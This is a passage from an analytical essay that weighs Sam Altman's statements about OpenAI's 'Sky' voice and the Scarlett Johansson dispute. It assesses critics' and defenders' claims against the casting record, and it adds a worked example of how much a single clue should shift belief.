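"Yeah, it's not her voice. It's not supposed to be," Altman replied. "I'm sorry for the confusion. Clearly, you think it is, but." He said people would have "different opinions about how much voices sound alike, but we don't". He repeated that it was not the same voice, started to say what OpenAI thought, broke off, and ended with "I'm not sure what else to say."

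In a report that SecurityWeek republished as *OpenAI's Altman Sidesteps Questions About Governance, Johansson at UN AI Summit*, the Associated Press judged that Altman had avoided the question. It added that Thompson didn't follow up and that The Atlantic had struck a deal with OpenAI the day before.

That judgment is mostly fair. "We don't" is a partial answer, because if nobody at OpenAI thought that Sky sounded like Johansson, adding her would not have meant having the same voice twice. But Thompson had also given Altman a chance to say why he wanted her in particular, and Altman didn't take it. He could have said that he wanted a famous name, or that he thought her voice would comfort people, which is what Johansson remembered him telling her. Neither answer would have conflicted with the casting record.

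Lawyers may have told him to say as little as possible, which would make his reticence understandable but his answer no more informative. He does not seem to have given a fuller one since. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) interviewed Adam Bhala Lough, a filmmaker who said the Johansson affair had given him "license" to make a deepfake of Altman for a documentary. The article still relied on OpenAI's 2024 statements for the company's side of the story. Murati's few sentences to Swisher explain how Sky and the approach to Johansson came to overlap better than anything Altman is known to have said in public.

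### Falsehood, omission or carelessness?

A false statement is not a lie if the speaker believes it. An omission is misleading when it leaves people with a false belief that the speaker could easily have corrected. A remark is careless when the speaker should have seen that people would misunderstand it, even if he didn't intend them to.

Nobody has shown that any of Altman's public statements about Sky was false. The one most likely to be false is his claim that the voice was "never intended to resemble" Johansson's. An email in which someone on the casting team praised an audition for sounding like Johansson would disprove it. Showing that Altman had lied would also require evidence that he knew the claim was false.

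The May 19 blog post is the clearest misleading omission in the affair. OpenAI published it, but Altman knew the missing facts better than anyone and let a day pass without supplying them. His own statement on May 20 was also incomplete, but it misled less because Johansson had already made public his approaches to her and her lawyers' letters. In Geneva, his audience could at least tell that he was not answering.

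Altman's "her" post was careless if he meant only the film, and worse if he meant Johansson's voice, because he would have been encouraging the public to believe in a connection that Murati was denying to reporters the same day.

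## How have critics and defenders used the episode to judge Altman?

Critics made some of their harshest judgments of Altman in the two days between Johansson's statement on May 20, 2024, and The Washington Post's report on the casting, published on the evening of May 22. OpenAI had already said when the casting took place, but nobody outside the company had checked the dates. Johansson had also just revealed two approaches to her that OpenAI had left out of its explanation, so it was reasonable to distrust the rest.

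### The charge that OpenAI got around her refusal

In a May 20 essay, Casey Newton, the technology journalist behind Platformer, wrote that Altman had wanted Johansson's voice to make *Her* real, that she had declined, and that OpenAI "proceeded anyway with a voice as similar to hers as it could get". He also called it a "voice clone", and added in parentheses that the old board's complaint about Altman's candor "seems worth revisiting in light of Johansson's experience with him".

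The casting record undercuts the first part, both the idea of a substitute hired after a refusal and the idea of a clone.

Newton's complaint about May 2024 remains valid. Altman was still trying to recruit Johansson when he posted the title of her film, and OpenAI showed the product before she had answered. Newton also found the demonstration's flirting hard to reconcile with Altman's earlier statement to him that OpenAI would not pursue tools that doubled as romantic companions. That raises a question about whether Altman kept his word, regardless of whose voice it was, though a flirtatious demonstration is not quite a companion product.

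His remark about the board holds in a weaker form. Johansson never accused Altman of lying to her, and if he was less than candid with her, it was by not telling her something. In *Do Not Mess With Scarlett Johansson*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed among the facts he considered undisputed that OpenAI had not told her about Sky. The casting record strengthens this complaint, because the voice already existed when Altman first called her. But it isn't known whether he had noticed any likeness by then.

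Newton's page has no correction. Sherwood News republished the essay as *How worried should we be about OpenAI's leadership?*, and its copy still included "voice clone" in November 2026. Newton may have revised his view elsewhere.

The technology writer Ed Zitron went further on May 21, writing in *Sam Altman Is Full Of Shit* that OpenAI had "lied to the media multiple times". His first example was Murati's denial that Sky was meant to sound like Johansson, but the casting record supports her denial. He had better grounds for complaining that OpenAI had spoken of "conversations" with Johansson's representatives without disclosing that she had turned the company down.

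Zvi also thought that OpenAI had lied, but two of his points hold up even if it had not. In March 2024, OpenAI had written that any broad release of synthetic voices should come with a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. Zvi thought Johansson should have been the first name on it. He also quoted Nitasha Tiku, who later wrote The Washington Post's casting report. In September 2023, she had told an OpenAI executive that Sky sounded like Johansson and asked whether this was intentional, and he said it was not.

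At least one executive had heard about the likeness eight months before the dispute. OpenAI could reply that it meant the list to stop people from cloning celebrities, not to exclude hired actors who speak naturally. Even so, someone should probably have checked, and failing to do so would make OpenAI careless rather than dishonest.

### Consent

CNN's Allison Morrow, in *Shocking*, summed up the affair the same week: "A woman rejected a man's request, twice, and he responded like a child". According to Morrow's own longer account, Johansson had rejected him once, and OpenAI released the product before she could answer the second request. Morrow reported OpenAI's claim that the voice was another actress's but did not mention The Washington Post's records, and her page shows no later revision.

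Johansson's refusal to lend her own voice did not oblige OpenAI to discard recordings that another woman had already made. To show that OpenAI violated Johansson's consent, a critic has to argue either that it picked a sound-alike because she said no, which the dates contradict, or that using a similar voice in itself requires her permission.

CASMI, an AI safety center at Northwestern University, accepted that OpenAI might well have used another actress, but argued that a company cannot love someone's voice and then use a similar one without explicit permission, "regardless of how the voice was obtained". No casting document could refute this argument, but it would give Johansson a veto over the work of any actress who happens to sound like her.

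Hassan Ali Kanu, writing in The American Prospect after the records came out, focused more on the marketing. He acknowledged that OpenAI had hired someone else, but thought it had still exploited Johansson's screen persona by repeatedly signaling that *Her* had inspired the feature. He quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor, who said that AI companies hint at science fiction, but "when confronted they tend to back off and say we didn't mean that".

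Altman knew that Johansson did not want to be associated with the product, and he posted the title of her film anyway. This seems the best version of the consent complaint. Kanu overreaches when he writes that the company hinted she had agreed. Nobody at OpenAI said so, although some of her friends wondered whether she had taken part.

### The defense

Altman's defenders argue that OpenAI hired the actress before approaching Johansson, that the actress spoke in her natural voice, and that a famous person does not own every voice resembling her own. Siegler concluded from the documents that the resemblance was incidental. His defense was stronger on the casting than on the launch. He noted that a handful of OpenAI employees besides Altman had posted references to *Her* at the launch, and he thought that using somebody else's film to promote the product might be a problem.

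The blogger Manton Reece (2024), in *Sky narrative wrap-up, for now*, felt that the casting report had confirmed his first impression. He blamed the reaction on general hostility to OpenAI, writing that once the narrative turns against a company, "everything that follows will be viewed through a ...". But he allowed that Johansson might have a legal case.

Some people changed their minds, including John Gruber of Daring Fireball. On May 20, in *OpenAI and Sam Altman Ripped Off Scarlett Johansson's Voice* (2024), he asked whether anyone really believed that OpenAI had not trained Sky on Johansson's recordings. He compared the unnamed actress to the girlfriend a boy claims to have in Canada. Three days later, in *OpenAI Shows Records and Plays Recordings for Washington Post* (2024), he admitted he had been suspicious and wrote that the Post's report seemed to clear the company, though he still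 had doubts about its legal position.

Andrés Guadamuz, who writes the law blog TechnoLlama, also believed the accusation at first, although the timeline bothered him because a working voice assistant must have taken months to build. Then he listened to the clips side by side and could not hear a resemblance. To him, Johansson sounds raspy, while Sky sounds higher and more nasal. The casting report settled most of his remaining doubts, but not those about Altman's "her" post and the approaches to Johansson.

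Molly Roberts updated her Washington Post opinion piece, *What Scarlett Johansson vs. ChatGPT says about AI*, to acknowledge that the newspaper's reporting supported OpenAI's story about the actress who voiced Sky. But she still dismissed the idea of a coincidence as "more fantastical than the robot apocalypse" and wrote that OpenAI had brazenly borrowed Samantha to build Sky.

Others kept to the original story. On May 23 Spiked's *Scarlett Johansson vs the Big Tech rip-off merchants* (2024) referred to "OpenAI's attempt to impersonate ScarJo". Four days later the lawyers Michael Borella and Joshua Rich (2024) argued that Johansson had a persuasive case because OpenAI had asked her, heard her refuse, and then hired someone with a remarkably similar voice, but they had the order of events backward. In NPR's *Unpacking the OpenAI-Scarlett Johansson controversy* (2024), Charlie Warzel of The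 Atlantic was more careful, saying that after the star says no, "perhaps" the company "goes and does it anyhow".

On ownership, the consumer group Public Knowledge published an analysis that was more doubtful of Johansson's claim than Bergmayer's comments to CNN, though its arguments do little to clear OpenAI. The group questioned whether the public would recognize the voice as Johansson's, since people associate her more with her face than her voice. It also suggested that OpenAI was trying to evoke the character Samantha rather than the actress, which might make this a copyright matter for the film's owners.

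None of these defenses explains why Altman wanted Johansson when he already had Sky. Rani Molla, in *OpenAI hired the actress who is not Scarlett Johansson to voice "Sky"*, guessed, as Siegler did, that Altman had noticed the likeness, and added that he may have feared it would get the company into trouble. That would be awkward for Altman after his answer in Geneva, but there is no direct evidence for it.

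### Why critics saw a pattern

Many critics saw the dispute as the example that the board had not given when it dismissed Altman. Axios' *Scarlett Johansson scandal puts OpenAI's Sam Altman back in the hot seat* (2024) reported that a growing number of them were responding, "Oh, this is what you were talking about." The journalist Shakeel Hashim, whom Zvi quoted, thought it was increasingly clear that the directors had fired Altman for the reason they gave. Some people on X called for Altman to resign.

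Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted to dismiss Altman, and Jan Leike had both left OpenAI earlier that month. They had led its "superalignment" team, which worked on the long-term risks of advanced AI, and OpenAI disbanded the team after they left. The company had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Leike said the team had been "struggling for compute".

Days before Johansson's statement, Vox had revealed the terms OpenAI imposed on departing employees. As Platformer summarized them, the agreements banned former staff from criticizing the company for life and from acknowledging that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused to sign lost their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. *OpenAI: Fallout* (Zvi, 2024) added that OpenAI had given people only a short time to sign. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity,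 that he had not known about the terms, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". He promised to change them.

On May 28, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed Altman, gave a fuller account of their reasons on a podcast, The TED AI Show. Meyer (2024), in *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud*, picked out three of her allegations:

- OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 without warning its own board.

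- Altman did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while claiming to have no financial interest in the company.

- On several occasions he gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.

OpenAI said it was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. It cited an independent review, which had found that the board did not act over product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. This does not answer Toner's complaint, which was about what Altman told the board, because that list does not cover it.

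Meyer counted the Johansson dispute among several reasons to see Altman as "fundamentally untrustworthy". Toner's account and the exit agreements strengthen that argument considerably because neither depends on the Sky dispute. Toner was describing what Altman had told a board she sat on, and the exit terms were in writing.

The other items on critics' lists are weaker evidence about Altman's candor. Leike resigned over OpenAI's priorities, and the missing computing power suggests a broken promise rather than a false statement. Critics also reason in a circle if they read the "her" post as sly because the board called Altman less than candid, then cite the post as proof that the board was right.

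### How much should one episode count?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the "her" post can prove by itself. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI deliberately imitated Johansson, and that Altman had a 60% chance of posting "her" if it did and a 40% chance if it did not and he was thinking only of the film. In 200 imaginary cases, 100 with imitation and 100 without, he would post it 60 times in the first group and 40 times in the second. Imitation would be present in 60 of the 100 cases with a post, so the reader's estimate should rise from 50% to 60%.

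Someone who has seen the casting record should start with a lower probability of imitation. If they start at 10%, the same post would raise it to only about 14%.

Critics often listed the post alongside Altman's naming *Her* as his favorite film and his remark that it had inspired OpenAI. These are largely one clue, because a man who loves a film is more likely to praise it and to post its title whatever his company has done. Counting them as three independent clues, each as strong as the post in this example, would raise even odds to 77%, when the probability should stay much closer to 60%.

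Zvi gave GPT-4o some of the evidence that Johansson's lawyers would use, along with OpenAI's denials, and it put the chance of a coincidence below 10%. By his description, he did not include the casting record, so the figure mostly reflects which evidence he chose.

Among people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI, some thought that Altman had behaved badly but that the exit agreements were more harmful. That view was reasonable, because the agreements could silence the people best placed to warn the public. The same people also worried that critics would stop asking whether OpenAI was a responsible developer of AI and start sneering at every mistake Altman made. Others replied that each new example of unprincipled behavior should lower trust in him as someone building artificial general intelligence. These views are compatible, because a fairly minor incident can still reveal something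 about a person's character. How much this one reveals depends on what Altman did, and the early accusations were partly wrong about that.

A reader commenting on Zvi's post gave another reason for distrust. OpenAI had defended the name ChatGPT because it reminded users that they were not talking to a person, and hiring a beloved actress to put them at ease would work against that. The reader argued that if the company dropped a safety principle for such a shallow reason, it was unlikely to keep more important ones under real pressure. This argument relies on the offer to Johansson, which nobody disputes, not on where Sky's voice came from. But the choice of a name is a minor matter, so it is weak evidence of how the company would treat a more important principle.

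### Later retellings

Johansson remained critical of Altman. In July 2024, *Black Widow Scarlett Johansson bites back* (Berger, 2024) reported her saying that he would make a good Marvel villain.

Karen Hao recounts the dispute in *Empire of AI*, her 2025 book about OpenAI and Altman, according to The Irish Times' *Karen Hao on AI tech bosses*. The newspaper's interviewer opened with her own account, in which Johansson and "a phalanx of lawyers" defeat the company. The interviewer left out the other actress and did not report what Hao concludes from the episode. In January 2026 Fortune called the dispute a "legal fight", which overstates an exchange that involved two lawyers' letters.

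In April 2026 The New Yorker published a 16,000-word investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz into whether Altman can be trusted. Kate Klonick interviewed them for Lawfare in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026). She focused on possible fraud, safety problems at OpenAI, and national security, including Altman's dealings in the Gulf. Lawfare's summary of the interview does not mention Johansson.

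In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* (2026), Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of Altman, welcomed the investigation as a vindication of his warnings. Spiked quoted him as writing in 2024, "Scarlett said 'no'. That didn't stop Sam", but he did not mention her in the 2026 post. Neither his post nor Lawfare's summary suggests that the case against Altman in 2026 relied on the voice dispute.

The original accusation still circulates. In August 2026, TechRadar's *When I heard the released demo, I was shocked* referred to OpenAI's "impersonation of the 'Her' actor". The columnist, Keumars Afifi-Sabet, wrote that Johansson declined and that Altman "pushed on" with a voice nearly indistinguishable from hers, but he did not mention the actress who had recorded it. Newton could not have seen the casting report when he made a similar charge, but the report had been public for more than two years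 when this column appeared.
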